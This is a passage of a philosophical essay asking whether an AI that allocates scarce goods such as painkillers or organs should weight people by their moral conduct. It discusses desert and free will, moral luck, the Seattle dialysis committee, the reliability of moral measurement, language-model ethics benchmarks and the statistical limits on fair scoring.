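The argument from incentives meets both requirements because it counts everyone's suffering equally when comparing results. But a machine that acts on it may still choose Ana over Ben every time they need the same dose. Only requiring equal chances rules that out, but this would also make the surgical robot toss a coin between the woman and her attacker.

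Mill's definition isn't in the table because we can't use it to rule out any of the four views until we know which considerations are relevant. An AI that counts Ben's cruelty against him is biased if that cruelty has no bearing on who should get a painkiller, but if it does, an AI that ignores it may be treating Ana unjustly.

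## Whether anyone is responsible enough to deserve more or less

Ben was cruel to a colleague twenty years ago. He had a short temper and enjoyed frightening people, and he owed those traits to his genes, his parents and whatever else had happened to him by then. With the same genes and parents, Ana might have been cruel too. Cooper thought bad people are not to blame for being the way they are. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody ever deserves to fare better or worse than anyone else. If they are right, we can't justify giving Ana the painkiller by saying she deserves it.

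### Strawson's Basic Argument

The British philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, defends what he calls the Basic Argument. In outline, it goes like this:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in some crucial respects.
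3. To be truly responsible for how they are, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and brought it about.
4. Nobody can make such a choice without already having some values or preferences to choose by.
5. To be responsible for the choice, they must also have chosen those values, which they could do only by using still earlier values, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

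Suppose Ben decided at thirty to be tougher on people. He did so because of what he valued then, which depended on what he had valued at twenty, and so on back to a childhood he didn't choose. Strawson accepts that Ben can change, but whether he tries to become kinder, and how well he succeeds, will depend on what he is already like. If some of his decisions were partly random, that wouldn't make him more responsible for them, because nobody is responsible for a random event.

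Strawson thinks that no reward or punishment is ultimately just, however small. The responsibility he denies is the kind that would make it at least intelligible to say that some people justly go to hell and others to heaven. Lowering Ben's weight from 1 to 0.9 is far less severe than sending him to hell, but Strawson's argument would still apply. In his view, rewarding people for their actions is exactly as just as rewarding them for their natural hair colour, so kind people would no more deserve extra weight than redheads would.

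The second step is the one to resist, as Strawson himself says. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports this step and partly contradicts it. We condemn envious people, for instance, without asking whether they chose to be envious. But we often condemn them less when we learn how they became envious, so common sense doesn't clearly refute Strawson.

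### Pereboom's four cases

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four cases, which Caruso (2014) summarises. In each, a man called Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason selfishly just before he decides. He would not have killed White otherwise, according to a summary published by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology.
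2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason this way before he was old enough to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing, in a universe where the past and the laws of nature cause everything that happens.

Plum can understand moral reasons and act on them in all four cases, and he has no irresistible urge to kill. Most people would excuse him in the first case. Pereboom finds no difference between any case and the next that would make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so he excuses Plum in the fourth case too.

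Buckareff replies in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation prevents Plum from acting intentionally at all. If so, excusing him in the first case gives us no reason to excuse ordinary people. This is a good reply to the first case, but it is harder to apply to the third, where nobody interferes with Plum as an adult. Michael McKenna starts with the fourth case. He thinks it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility there, and that if the cases really are alike, it isn't clear in the first case either. The four cases therefore show that it is hard to draw a line between manipulation and upbringing, but not that we must excuse everyone.

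Pereboom denies only what he calls basic desert. According to Caruso and Pereboom's *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, someone has basic desert if they deserve blame or praise just because of what they knowingly did, and not because blaming or praising them has good results. The argument that Ana's kindness makes her relief worth more relies on basic desert. Pereboom's denial doesn't affect Sidgwick's useful sort of desert, which isn't basic. Unlike Strawson, Pereboom thinks basic desert is at least possible. We would have it if we could cause our own choices without anything causing us to do so, but he thinks this conflicts with our best physical theories.

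### Responding to reasons

Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible even if earlier events cause everything they do. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a leading version of this view. They hold, roughly, that people are responsible if they act from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Ben knew that cruelty was wrong. Suppose he would have left his colleague alone if their manager had been watching. That suggests he could control himself when he had reason to. A man with a severe delusion might have attacked the colleague whoever was watching.

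This explains well why we blame Ben and excuse the deluded man, and it doesn't require anyone to have created himself. Strawson agrees that people can be responsible in this sense, but says it can't make punishment ultimately just, which he says many compatibilists happily admit. The compatibilist reply is therefore more useful for showing that Ben owes his colleague an apology than for showing that his pain matters less than Ana's. Someone could accept that Ben was fully in control of himself and still question whether that is relevant to giving him a painkiller.

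### Two careless drivers

Nagel's *Moral Luck* asks how far we can judge people for things that depend on luck. Suppose two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one car, the driver can't stop in time, and the child dies. The other driver gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver much more, although neither driver controlled where the child ran. This judgment conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, under which we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things they control.

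Nagel identifies four kinds of luck, and all of them can affect careless drivers.

| Kind of luck | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resultant | How things turn out | A child runs in front of only one of the cars |
| Circumstantial | The situations a person faces | A third person is just as careless but lives near a station and never drives |
| Constitutive | A person's temperament and abilities | Both drivers are forgetful by nature |
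| Causal | The earlier events that lead to a choice | Each driver's past leads him to put off going to the garage |

If the machine is meant to weight people by how badly they have behaved, it should give the two drivers the same weight. Some philosophers think we put more blame on the driver who kills someone because we usually don't know how careless people were, so we treat a death as evidence of carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery that support this. When people compared a harmful case with a harmless one, they tended to blame both agents equally. When each person saw only one case, those who saw the harmful one blamed the agent more, mainly because they thought he had been more negligent. A machine that had both drivers' garage records could judge their carelessness from those instead.

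But suppose 100,000 people drive with neglected brakes and only one of them kills a child. If an AI weights these drivers alike, it can't lower that driver's weight as much as many people would want without doing the same to the 99,999 who hurt nobody. If that seems too harsh, it must barely lower the weight of the driver who killed the child.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman says the driver who kills is responsible for more things than the other driver, but not to a higher degree. An AI could therefore record the death against that driver, and expect him to compensate the family, without giving his welfare less weight than the other driver's.

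If the child survived, and the child and the driver responsible both needed the same liver, McMahan would put that driver last. Liability would still distinguish between the two drivers, because the lucky one has put nobody in need, although he is no better a person.

### Upbringing and temptation

Nagel points out that someone who became an officer in a concentration camp might have lived a quiet, harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. A man who left Germany for Argentina in 1930 for business reasons might have become such an officer if he had stayed. The two may have started with the same character, but their moral records are very different because only one of them lived under the Nazis.

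Zimmerman would judge both men equally, because he thinks people are responsible for what they would freely have done in other circumstances. A machine that followed him would have to lower people's weights for crimes they never had the chance to commit. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never learned to resist tyranny. She would collaborate with a regime like the Nazis if she lived under one, but Hanna thinks she is less culpable than someone who really did. Most people would probably agree. Zimmerman's approach may also remove the difference between Ana and Ben, since Ana might have been just as cruel if she had lived Ben's life.

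Bad luck in childhood seems to make bad conduct more likely. In 1989 the American psychologist Cathy Spatz Widom reported that about 26 per cent of children whom courts had found to be victims of abuse or neglect were arrested as juveniles, compared with 17 per cent of similar children without such a history. But most of the mistreated children had no juvenile arrest, so one might conclude that a bad childhood lowers responsibility without removing it.

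We can write this as a formula. Suppose cruelty like Ben's would lower the weight of a fully responsible person by $k$, and Ben is responsible to a degree $r$ between 0 and 1. His weight is then

$$w = 1-rk.$$

If $k$ is 0.4 and his childhood halves his responsibility, his weight is 0.8 instead of 0.6. Strawson would reply that $r$ is zero for everyone, because people are no more responsible for overcoming a bad childhood than for having one. The formula therefore depends on the compatibilist view that responsibility is a capacity to respond to reasons. That capacity varies, since exhaustion, addiction or early violence can make it much harder for people to control themselves.

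Anyone who adjusts Ben's weight for bad luck should also adjust Ana's for good luck. If she had loving parents and is sympathetic by nature, being kind has taken her little effort. Kant thought that a man who helps people out of duty, despite feeling little sympathy, shows more worth than one who helps because he is good-natured. On that view, Ben might deserve more credit for one difficult act of restraint than Ana does for a week of easy kindness. An AI that adjusted for luck could therefore give the kinder person less weight.

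### Bonuses without penalties

Some people may accept a bonus for Ana but refuse to penalise Ben. One reason to treat good and bad conduct differently comes from Susan Wolf, who argued in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) that someone can deserve praise for doing right even if she couldn't have done otherwise, but can deserve blame for doing wrong only if she could have. If a woman is too kind to walk past a drowning child, we don't think less of her kindness for that. But if Ben really couldn't have stopped himself, blaming him seems unfair. Caruso and Pereboom reject this asymmetry, since they deny basic desert for good conduct as well as bad.

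Even if Wolf is right about praise and blame, rewarding Ana has the same effect as penalising Ben when both need the same dose. Only the ratio of their weights matters, so raising Ana's to 1.25 and leaving Ben's at 1 is equivalent to leaving Ana's at 1 and lowering Ben's to 0.8. If their needs are equal, either change reduces Ben's chance of relief from 50 per cent to zero.

When more people need the same thing, it matters whether the machine gives bonuses for good behaviour or penalties for bad behaviour, and bonuses can be less fair. Suppose ten people need one dose equally, so a lottery would give each a 10 per cent chance. If a bonus gets Ana the dose, the other nine lose their chance, including people who have never hurt anyone. If the machine instead penalises Ben by leaving him out of the lottery, only he loses his chance, and everyone else's rises to about 11 per cent. Bonuses can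 avoid penalising people only if they are things nobody else needs, such as thanks or a medal.

A defender could say that Ben only misses out on a benefit, and that people don't need to do anything wrong to miss out on one. Shaw (2024) considers this distinction between burdens and missed benefits in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health*, but assumes that health care is so fundamental that going without it counts as a burden. The same assumption is reasonable for a painkiller. An AI that shared out theatre tickets could more easily claim that people who got none had only missed a benefit.

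### What to do when desert is uncertain

Philosophers are unlikely to settle the question of free will before machines have to decide who gets what. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 59 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 14 per cent towards free will that requires determinism to be false, and 12 per cent towards the view that there is no free will. These figures don't give the probability that Ana deserves more relief than Ben, because a compatibilist can think both are responsible but neither deserves extra pain.

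Suppose the machine thinks there is a probability $p$ that Ana deserves twice Ben's weight, and that otherwise they should have equal weights. If it averages the two possibilities, Ben's weight is 1 and Ana's is

$$2p + (1-p) = 1+p.$$

If the dose would spare Ana 6 units of pain or Ben 10, the machine gives it to Ana only if $6(1+p)>10$, which means that $p$ must be above two thirds. But if they would gain the same amount, she gets it even if $p$ is one in a thousand. Doubts about desert therefore protect Ben when he needs the dose more, but not when there is an exact tie. (The machine must also consider the chance that Ben deserves more than Ana, perhaps because his life has been so much worse.)

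Shaw thinks that averaging is the wrong approach when people could suffer serious harm. She writes about patients who have damaged their own health. At one point, more than a third of the local bodies that arranged care for England's National Health Service restricted some planned operations for smokers or obese patients until they had completed a fitness programme. The usual justification was medical, but Shaw asks whether responsibility could justify such policies. Criminal courts must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and she argues that we should be similarly sure that patients are morally responsible before we harm them on that ground. She thinks experts disagree too much about responsibility for us to be that sure.

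She adds that even if someone is responsible for their conduct, a penalty requires that the conduct was wrong and that the penalty is proportionate to it. If a machine is 80 per cent sure of each of these three conditions, and they are independent, it should be only about 51 per cent sure that all three hold. To be 95 per cent sure of all three, it would need to be more than 98 per cent sure of each. Ben's cruelty was more clearly wrong than smoking is, so that part of Shaw's argument is weaker in his case. But it is far from clear that going without a painkiller is a proportionate penalty for being cruel to a colleague twenty years earlier.

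Shaw is more tolerant of minor burdens, such as taxes on cigarettes. But even a small bonus in weight for good conduct can cause someone else a large loss. If a 1 per cent bonus decides who gets the only liver, the other patient may die.

The best objection to requiring near certainty about responsibility is that, when there isn't enough for everyone, someone has to go without. A court that acquits a defendant for lack of proof doesn't have to imprison somebody else instead. But if two patients need the same organ, refusing to penalise the one who is probably responsible for his illness may mean that the other dies. Requiring near certainty before favouring her seems to protect him by disadvantaging her.

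Shaw replies that using responsibility as a tie-breaker would stigmatise patients and their families when they are most vulnerable, and might make people distrust their doctors. That may be true, but it is an argument about consequences and doesn't show that a tie-breaker requires near certainty. A stronger reply is that a coin toss gives both patients the same chance without accusing either of them. The patient who loses the toss is unlucky, but she can complain of injustice only if she deserved better odds, which is in doubt. This reply won't persuade someone who thinks she probably deserved them. Shaw's case for demanding proof is therefore much stronger when favouring the better-behaved person would leave more pain unrelieved than when both people would benefit equally.

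### What is left without desert

Someone could try to keep the merit view by separating desert from responsibility. Caruso and Pereboom point out that we can call Einstein an exceptionally original thinker without supposing that he deserves praise for it. Perhaps Ana is a better person than Ben, and happiness is worth more in better people, whatever made them that way. Ross's example of two universes doesn't require the virtuous to have created their own virtue. But kindness is then an unearned trait, like beauty. Shaw finds it odd to say that one man deserves £1,000,000 and another deserves nothing because the first was born with a more attractive chin. It seems just as odd to say that Ana deserves less pain because she was born with a sunnier temperament.

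The argument that favouring people who behave well reduces suffering does not depend on anyone deserving blame. Pereboom himself accepts measures that protect potential victims, repair relationships and help wrongdoers to improve. Similarly, we can quarantine someone who carries a dangerous infection through no fault of their own, but the quarantine should be no harsher than safety requires.

Equal consideration is also unaffected if no one deserves more or less, because it doesn't depend on desert. Denying desert removes the main reason for weighting people by their conduct, though it doesn't prove that the weights should be equal.

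Liability needs a separate defence. Caruso and Pereboom think a court can still order people to pay for damage they negligently caused, because the victims have a right to compensation and this requires only a weaker kind of responsibility. Ana could have a similar claim to the painkiller after Ben's firework burns them both. But on McMahan's account, liability requires moral responsibility for the harm. A toddler who scalded himself and Ana with a kettle would not be liable, whereas Ben could understand the danger and act on that understanding. A compatibilist can say that this makes it fair for Ben to go without the painkiller, since one of them must. Strawson would answer that Ben was just unlucky to be the sort of person who lets off fireworks indoors. Even so, Ana had no part in lighting the firework, and giving her the dose doesn't require thinking that Ben's pain matters less.

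## Whether moral conduct can be measured

Even if Ben is fully responsible for his cruelty, an AI can't count it against him without finding out what he did and how bad it was. To compare him with Ana, and with everyone else who might need a painkiller, the AI would need a conduct score, a measured estimate of how morally each person has behaved.

### What a conduct score would have to capture

Suppose Ana gives £100 to a hospice. How much credit she deserves depends on whether she wanted to help or to impress her employer, how hard it was for her to part with the money, and whether she could have given more. If she was mean until last year, the gift may also be a sign that she has changed.

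| What matters | Example | Records that might show it | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Ben humiliates a colleague | Convictions, complaints, messages, payments | Most private kindness and cruelty, and lies nobody noticed |
| Motives | Ana gives money to impress her employer | Messages in which she explains herself | Reasons she never tells anyone |
| Effort | Ben keeps his temper | Almost none | The insult he held back |
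| Opportunity | Ana has money to spare and Ben has debts | Income, working hours, family duties | What people would have done with chances they never had |
| Change | Ben becomes kinder at forty | Anything with a date on it | Whether he reformed or just stopped getting caught |

Records also capture some kinds of goodness better than others. A poor woman can look after her mother for ten years and leave hardly any record of it, while a rich man's donations appear on his bank statements.

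Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, give examples of acts that are easy to misread. Many vegetarians avoid meat for their own health, not for the animals. In one study they cite, 47 per cent of online workers gave financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus payment instead of donating it. An AI that saw only the payments would probably have judged these workers selfish.

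Even with perfect records of people's conduct, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each virtue. Sun and Schwitzgebel imagine two people, Abigail and Chien-Ho. Abigail is more compassionate and fairer, but Chien-Ho has more respect for authority and is purer. Given the same facts, a judge who cares only about compassion and fairness puts Abigail first, while a judge who gives all four virtues equal weight puts Chien-Ho first.

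Sun and Schwitzgebel think we can compare different virtues and vices only roughly, but that some people are still clearly morally worse than others. Stalin was clearly a worse man than Martin Luther King, whatever Stalin's virtues and King's vices. An AI might therefore be able to identify a torturer, but most people are in the middle of the range, where the order would often depend on how the AI's designers had chosen to combine the virtues.

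How much of this matters depends on what the score is for. If the reason for scoring people is that deserved welfare is worth more, the AI needs nearly everything in the table. Under the argument from incentives, it needs to record only acts that it can observe and people can choose to do, such as registering as an organ donor. For liability, it needs to know who lit the firework and what he understood about the danger, but not how he treats his neighbours.

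### The committee that chose dialysis patients

People have tried selecting patients by character before. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, invented a tube that stayed in a patient's arm and let doctors connect the patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly. Until then, permanent kidney failure had always been fatal. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) describes how a dialysis centre opened in Seattle in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients. More patients than that were medically suitable, so the county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous residents to choose among them.

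The members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They thought about drawing lots but decided instead to consider each candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, job, past performance and future potential.

Alexander (1962), a journalist at *Life* magazine, reconstructed one of the committee's discussions from its members' memories. They had two places and five candidates, none of whom could live long enough for another centre to open. The surgeon took one candidate's active role in his church as a sign of "character and moral strength"; the candidate was a small businessman. The labour leader told Alexander that a man's job, education and wealth meant nothing to him, but that a man ought to have some religion "because that indicates character". The committee chose the businessman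 and an aircraft worker with six children. It turned down a chemist, an accountant, and a housewife whose family couldn't afford to move to Seattle.

In a 1967 law review article that Sanford quotes, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system" that would count against creative people who didn't conform. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Thoreau, the American writer, never married, lived alone in a cabin for two years and went to jail for refusing to pay a tax.

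The criticism is fair. Knowing the candidates only by number kept the members from favouring their friends, but not from favouring people who lived like them. Churchgoing is easy to record, but it is at best weak evidence of kindness.

The committee also had a better reason to care about character. Dialysis meant two nights a week on the machine and a miserable diet, and the labour leader wanted patients who wouldn't give up. Doctors could have checked whether churchgoers kept to the treatment, but no check could have shown that they deserved to live more than chemists did.

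The state official on the committee thought the main problem was a lack of information. He complained that the committee was deciding on "a virtually intuitive basis" and wanted a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist to investigate the candidates. Alexander asked whether these investigators might have unconscious prejudices of their own. More information about Thoreau also wouldn't have made the members like him.

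According to the Institute of Medicine's *Kidney Failure and the Federal Government* (1991), other dialysis centres also limited treatment based on patients' social worth. In 1972 Congress extended public insurance to most Americans with kidney failure, and the committees were no longer needed.

### How stable moral behaviour is

An AI never sees everything a person does, so it has to guess the rest from a sample. That works only if people behave fairly consistently. As *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* explains, philosophers known as situationists have argued that most people don't have character traits that hold across situations, and many others have replied.

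The situationists rely on some famous experiments. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between tests of different kinds of honesty was only about 0.23, where 0 means that one test result gives no help in predicting another and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were late.

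More recent research has observed people in their daily lives. In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015) asked 186 American adults to wear a small device that recorded less than a minute of sound every 9 to 18 minutes over one or two weekends. Speech was present in 19,063 of the recordings, and three listeners checked each of these for 14 kinds of behaviour, such as showing sympathy, apologising, bragging and blaming.

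Two of the groups wore the device on two weekends. Among 73 adults in a meditation trial, the average correlation between weekends ten weeks apart was 0.52. Among 11 women with arthritis, a very small sample, it was 0.47 after four weeks. Bollich and colleagues found that the moral behaviour was at least as stable as habits with no moral significance, such as how often people use prepositions.

But the average combines very different correlations. In the group of 73, the correlation was 0.84 for apologising and 0.83 for offering help, but 0.05 for showing gratitude and 0.01 for bragging. If Ana thanked everybody she met one weekend, the AI could infer almost nothing about whether she would do so ten weeks later.

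Watching people for longer would help. If $r$ is the correlation between any two weekends, the reliability of an average over $k$ weekends, meaning the share of the differences between people's averages that reflects real and lasting differences, is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

When $r$ is 0.52, ten weekends give a reliability of about 0.92. For gratitude, where $r$ is 0.05, ten weekends give only 0.34, and a year of weekends gives 0.73. The same formula weakens Hartshorne and May's result, since nine honesty tests with an average correlation of 0.23 have a combined reliability of about 0.73.

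But people's behaviour may be stable only because they keep facing the same situations. Ben might be gentle at home every weekend and cruel at work every Monday. Bollich and colleagues say they didn't test whether people behave consistently across situations, and that the recordings couldn't capture cheating, heroism or motives.

Their figures also show how much circumstances matter. The third group, women with breast cancer and their partners, complained in 9.6 per cent of their recordings, compared with 5.8 per cent for the meditation group, and complaining counted as bad behaviour. They also offered help in 20.6 per cent of recordings, compared with 11.9 per cent, probably because people living with cancer have more occasion to help each other. An AI that scored people this way when allocating painkillers would mark patients down for complaining about being ill.

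Inconsistent behavior is a smaller problem for the view that people deserve less weight because of bad things they have done. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that a moral score could add up a person's acts, even if none of them predicted any other. But the AI would then need to know about all of the acts, or at least a fair sample of them.

### What friends know, and what people say about themselves

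The AI could instead ask people who know Ana and Ben. *Agreement on the perception of moral character* (Helzer, Furr and colleagues, 2014) compared how students and other local people rated themselves on six moral traits with how their friends, relatives or acquaintances rated them. Those who knew a participant agreed with one another and with the participant, both about character in general and about particular traits.

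*Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* also found moderately high agreement between pairs of people who knew each other well, this time about honesty, humility and proneness to guilt. But people tended to assume their friends were as moral as themselves. A reference for Ben might therefore partly describe the person who wrote it.

Agreement of this kind doesn't mean that the raters are right. Bollich's *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors* compared people's behaviour in audio recordings with what they and their friends reported. The two sets of reports agreed moderately well with each other, but neither matched the recorded behaviour well. The limits of the recordings may explain some of the mismatch, since a friend of many years has seen a lot that a weekend of short clips would miss. Even so, the mismatch is a problem for an AI that relies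 on references to judge how people behave.

PsyPost reports that more recent work by Victoria Pringle and colleagues, starting with a study of 266 Canadian undergraduates, divided impressions of moral character into what people and their acquaintances agree on, what only the people themselves believe, and what only others believe. An AI would have to decide which of the three to use, and its choice could greatly change how it rated a person with a good reputation compared with a person with a good opinion of himself.

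People's own accounts of their morality are especially unreliable. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* found that people rate their own morality more favourably than they can justify. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which prisoners rated themselves as more moral, kinder and more honest than the average member of the community, though not more law-abiding. Self-ratings would still rank people correctly if everyone exaggerated by the same amount, but good people may notice more of their own faults and so could rate themselves below worse people.

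Friends also exaggerate how moral a person is, often more than the person does. Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that the ideal witness is someone who knows the person well but doesn't particularly like them. Such witnesses are hard to find, and an AI that consulted them would give a lot of power to people such as former spouses.

### What language models add

A language model could read far more about Ana and Ben than any committee could, but this would help only if it could recognise good and bad conduct. The ETHICS tests measure something close to that ability. On the justice questions, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a model credit only if it classified every example in a related group correctly, so guessing would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. The best model of 2020 scored 59.9 per cent on the ordinary justice questions and 38.2 per cent on a harder set. Across all five subjects, it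 averaged 71.0 per cent on the ordinary questions and 47.9 per cent on the harder ones.

In 2023 Sergey Rodionov, Zarathustra Goertzel and Ben Goertzel reported that GPT-4 did much better on these tests than earlier models, and concluded that learning common human values isn't the hard problem in AI ethics. That seems right for clear cases. But the 2020 models were poor at recognising which cases people disagree about. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave them a mixture of clear and controversial cases, the models' uncertainty separated the two with a score of only 56 to 69 per cent, where 50 is chance. A machine that scored whole lives would need to be much better at this, because it would meet controversial cases all the time.

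Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, studied how models react when users say what they plan to do. He took 108 actions that people had already rated, from helping old people to lying to a partner, and turned them into 2,016 statements by imaginary users. Six models released by mid-2024 replied, and one of them, GPT-3.5, coded each reply as praise, criticism or neither. The correlation between the models' praise and the human ratings ranged from 0.65 for Llama 3 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5.

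These correlations are high, but they cover a very wide range of behaviour. Agreement was weaker within some categories of action, and an AI choosing between two ordinary patients would mostly be comparing people with similar records. Peterson also notes that the human ratings had been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on them. The models also rated plans rather than people, and anyone can announce a good plan.

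Working out what someone is like from their writing is harder. In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the Facebook posts of 1,000 people and estimate five broad personality traits. The average correlation with people's own questionnaire answers was about 0.29. One of the traits, agreeableness, is related to kindness, but none was a record of how anyone had behaved. On several traits the estimates were more accurate for women and younger people, so an AI that used them would make more mistakes about some groups than others.

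Even perfect agreement with human raters wouldn't show that a model's scores were right. A model trained on the Seattle committee's decisions might have learned to predict them without error, and it would have rated churchgoers higher. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that people once widely condemned homosexuality and having children outside marriage. A model that matched the average rater in 1950 would have given gay people and unmarried mothers low scores, and its high accuracy would have made those scores look more trustworthy.

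### Why most people flagged as cruel may be innocent

Suppose an AI only tries to identify the seriously cruel people in a population of a million. One per cent are seriously cruel, and the AI's test is right 95 per cent of the time, both for them and for everyone else.

| | Seriously cruel | Not seriously cruel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The test flags them | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
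| The test clears them | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |

The test flags 59,000 people, of whom 49,500, or 84 per cent, are innocent, because innocent people far outnumber cruel ones. For fewer than a tenth of the flagged people to be innocent, a test that still catches 95 per cent of cruel people would have to clear about 99.9 per cent of innocent people.

Testing the flagged people again would help if the second test's errors were unrelated to the first's. It would then flag 9,025 cruel people and 2,475 others, so only 22 per cent of those it flagged would be innocent. But two tests based on the same messages would probably misclassify the same jokes.

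A careful AI wouldn't treat everyone it had flagged as cruel, though. It would give each of them a 16 per cent chance of being cruel. If cruelty should halve a person's weight, the expected weight of someone it had flagged would be

$$1 - 0.16\times 0.5 = 0.92.$$

That is a much smaller penalty than the halving of weight that a proven torturer would get, and most of the people given it would still be innocent.

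### How uncertainty pulls the weights together

The same reasoning applies to scores on a scale. Someone with an extremely good score is probably good, but has probably also been lucky in what the AI happened to record. The AI should therefore move its estimate towards the average. If $\rho$ is the reliability of the score, the best simple estimate is

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \rho\,(\text{score}-\text{average}).$$

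If the measure's reliability is 0.4 and Ana scores 30 points above average, the AI should estimate that she is really 12 points above, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

Suppose a person's weight should rise or fall by 0.01 for each point their real conduct is above or below average, and Ben scores 30 points below average.

| Reliability of the score | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | How many times as much Ana counts |
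|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 1.63 |
| 0.4 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the reliability of a measure of moral conduct falls to zero, the weights it justifies become equal. Someone who firmly believes that kind people deserve more weight could therefore still want an AI to treat everyone almost alike, because it can't reliably tell who is kind.

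If a dose would spare Ana 6 units of pain or Ben 10, Ana gets it only if she counts for more than 1.67 times as much as he does. On these assumptions, that requires a reliability of at least 0.83. Exact ties are different, as they were with doubts about free will, because any reliability above zero puts Ana first when both would gain the same amount. A nearly worthless score could therefore decide every tie. To avoid this, a designer could have the AI ignore differences in weight below some minimum and toss a coin when the gains are equal.

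Shrinkage deals only with random error. Even if the Seattle committee had measured church attendance with almost perfect reliability, it would not have been measuring moral conduct.

The AI also has to decide which average to use. Suppose two people both score 80 on a test with a reliability of 0.4. The average is 60 in the first person's town and 40 in the second's. If the AI moves each score towards the average for that person's town, the first person gets 68 and the second gets 56. These may well be the most accurate estimates, but the second person's is 12 points lower because of how her neighbours behave. If the AI uses one average for everybody, it treats identical records alike but makes worse predictions.

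### Why a score can't be fair to two groups in every way

A related problem remains even when the designers choose their averages carefully. Suppose the score is a probability of being cruel. It is calibrated if, in each town, 30 per cent of people with a score of 0.3 are cruel, and likewise for other scores. We might also want its errors to be equal across the towns, so that innocent people get the same average score in both, and so do cruel people. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a score can't meet all these conditions unless both towns have the same proportion of cruel people or the score is never wrong.

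The proof is short. Let $p$ be the proportion of a town's people who are cruel, $y$ the average score of its cruel people, and $x$ the average score of everyone else. If the score is calibrated, the average score for the whole town must equal $p$, so

$$py + (1-p)x = p.$$

Rearranging gives

$$(1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y).$$

If the errors are equal, $x$ and $y$ are the same in both towns. But if $p$ differs between them, the equation can hold in both only if $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 1, which means the score is perfect.

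A yes-or-no test has a similar problem. Suppose 20 per cent of people in one town, Northam, are cruel, and 10 per cent in another, Southam, and the test catches 80 per cent of the cruel people in each. If the test sometimes flags innocent people, its designers can make flagged people equally likely to be cruel in both towns, or make innocent people equally likely to be flagged, but not both.

| | Innocent people flagged in Northam | Innocent people flagged in Southam | Flags that are right in Northam | Flags that are right in Southam |
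|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags equally trustworthy | 5% | 2.2% | 80% | 80% |
| Innocent people equally safe | 5% | 5% | 80% | 64% |

If a flag is equally likely to be correct in both places, an innocent person in Northam is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in Southam. Giving innocent people the same chance of being flagged in both places means wrongly flagging 250 more people in Southam, without helping anyone in Northam.

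A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a score used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people in one Florida county who were not charged with another crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Because the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, the theorem meant that no imperfect score could have had both equal error rates across the groups and equal reoffending rates at each score.

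The result matters for conduct scores because bad luck can affect how whole groups behave. The abused and neglected children in Widom's study, for example, were more likely than others to be arrested. An imperfect but calibrated score would have to have different error rates for these children than for others. It could well give the law-abiding ones worse scores than other law-abiding children, making them suffer a second time for their parents' conduct.

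### What happens when people know the score matters

The participants in these studies had little reason to cheat. Bollich and colleagues told participants that researchers would code many daily behaviours, but didn't mention morality. If access to medical care had depended on the recordings, people would surely have said thank you more often to appear moral.

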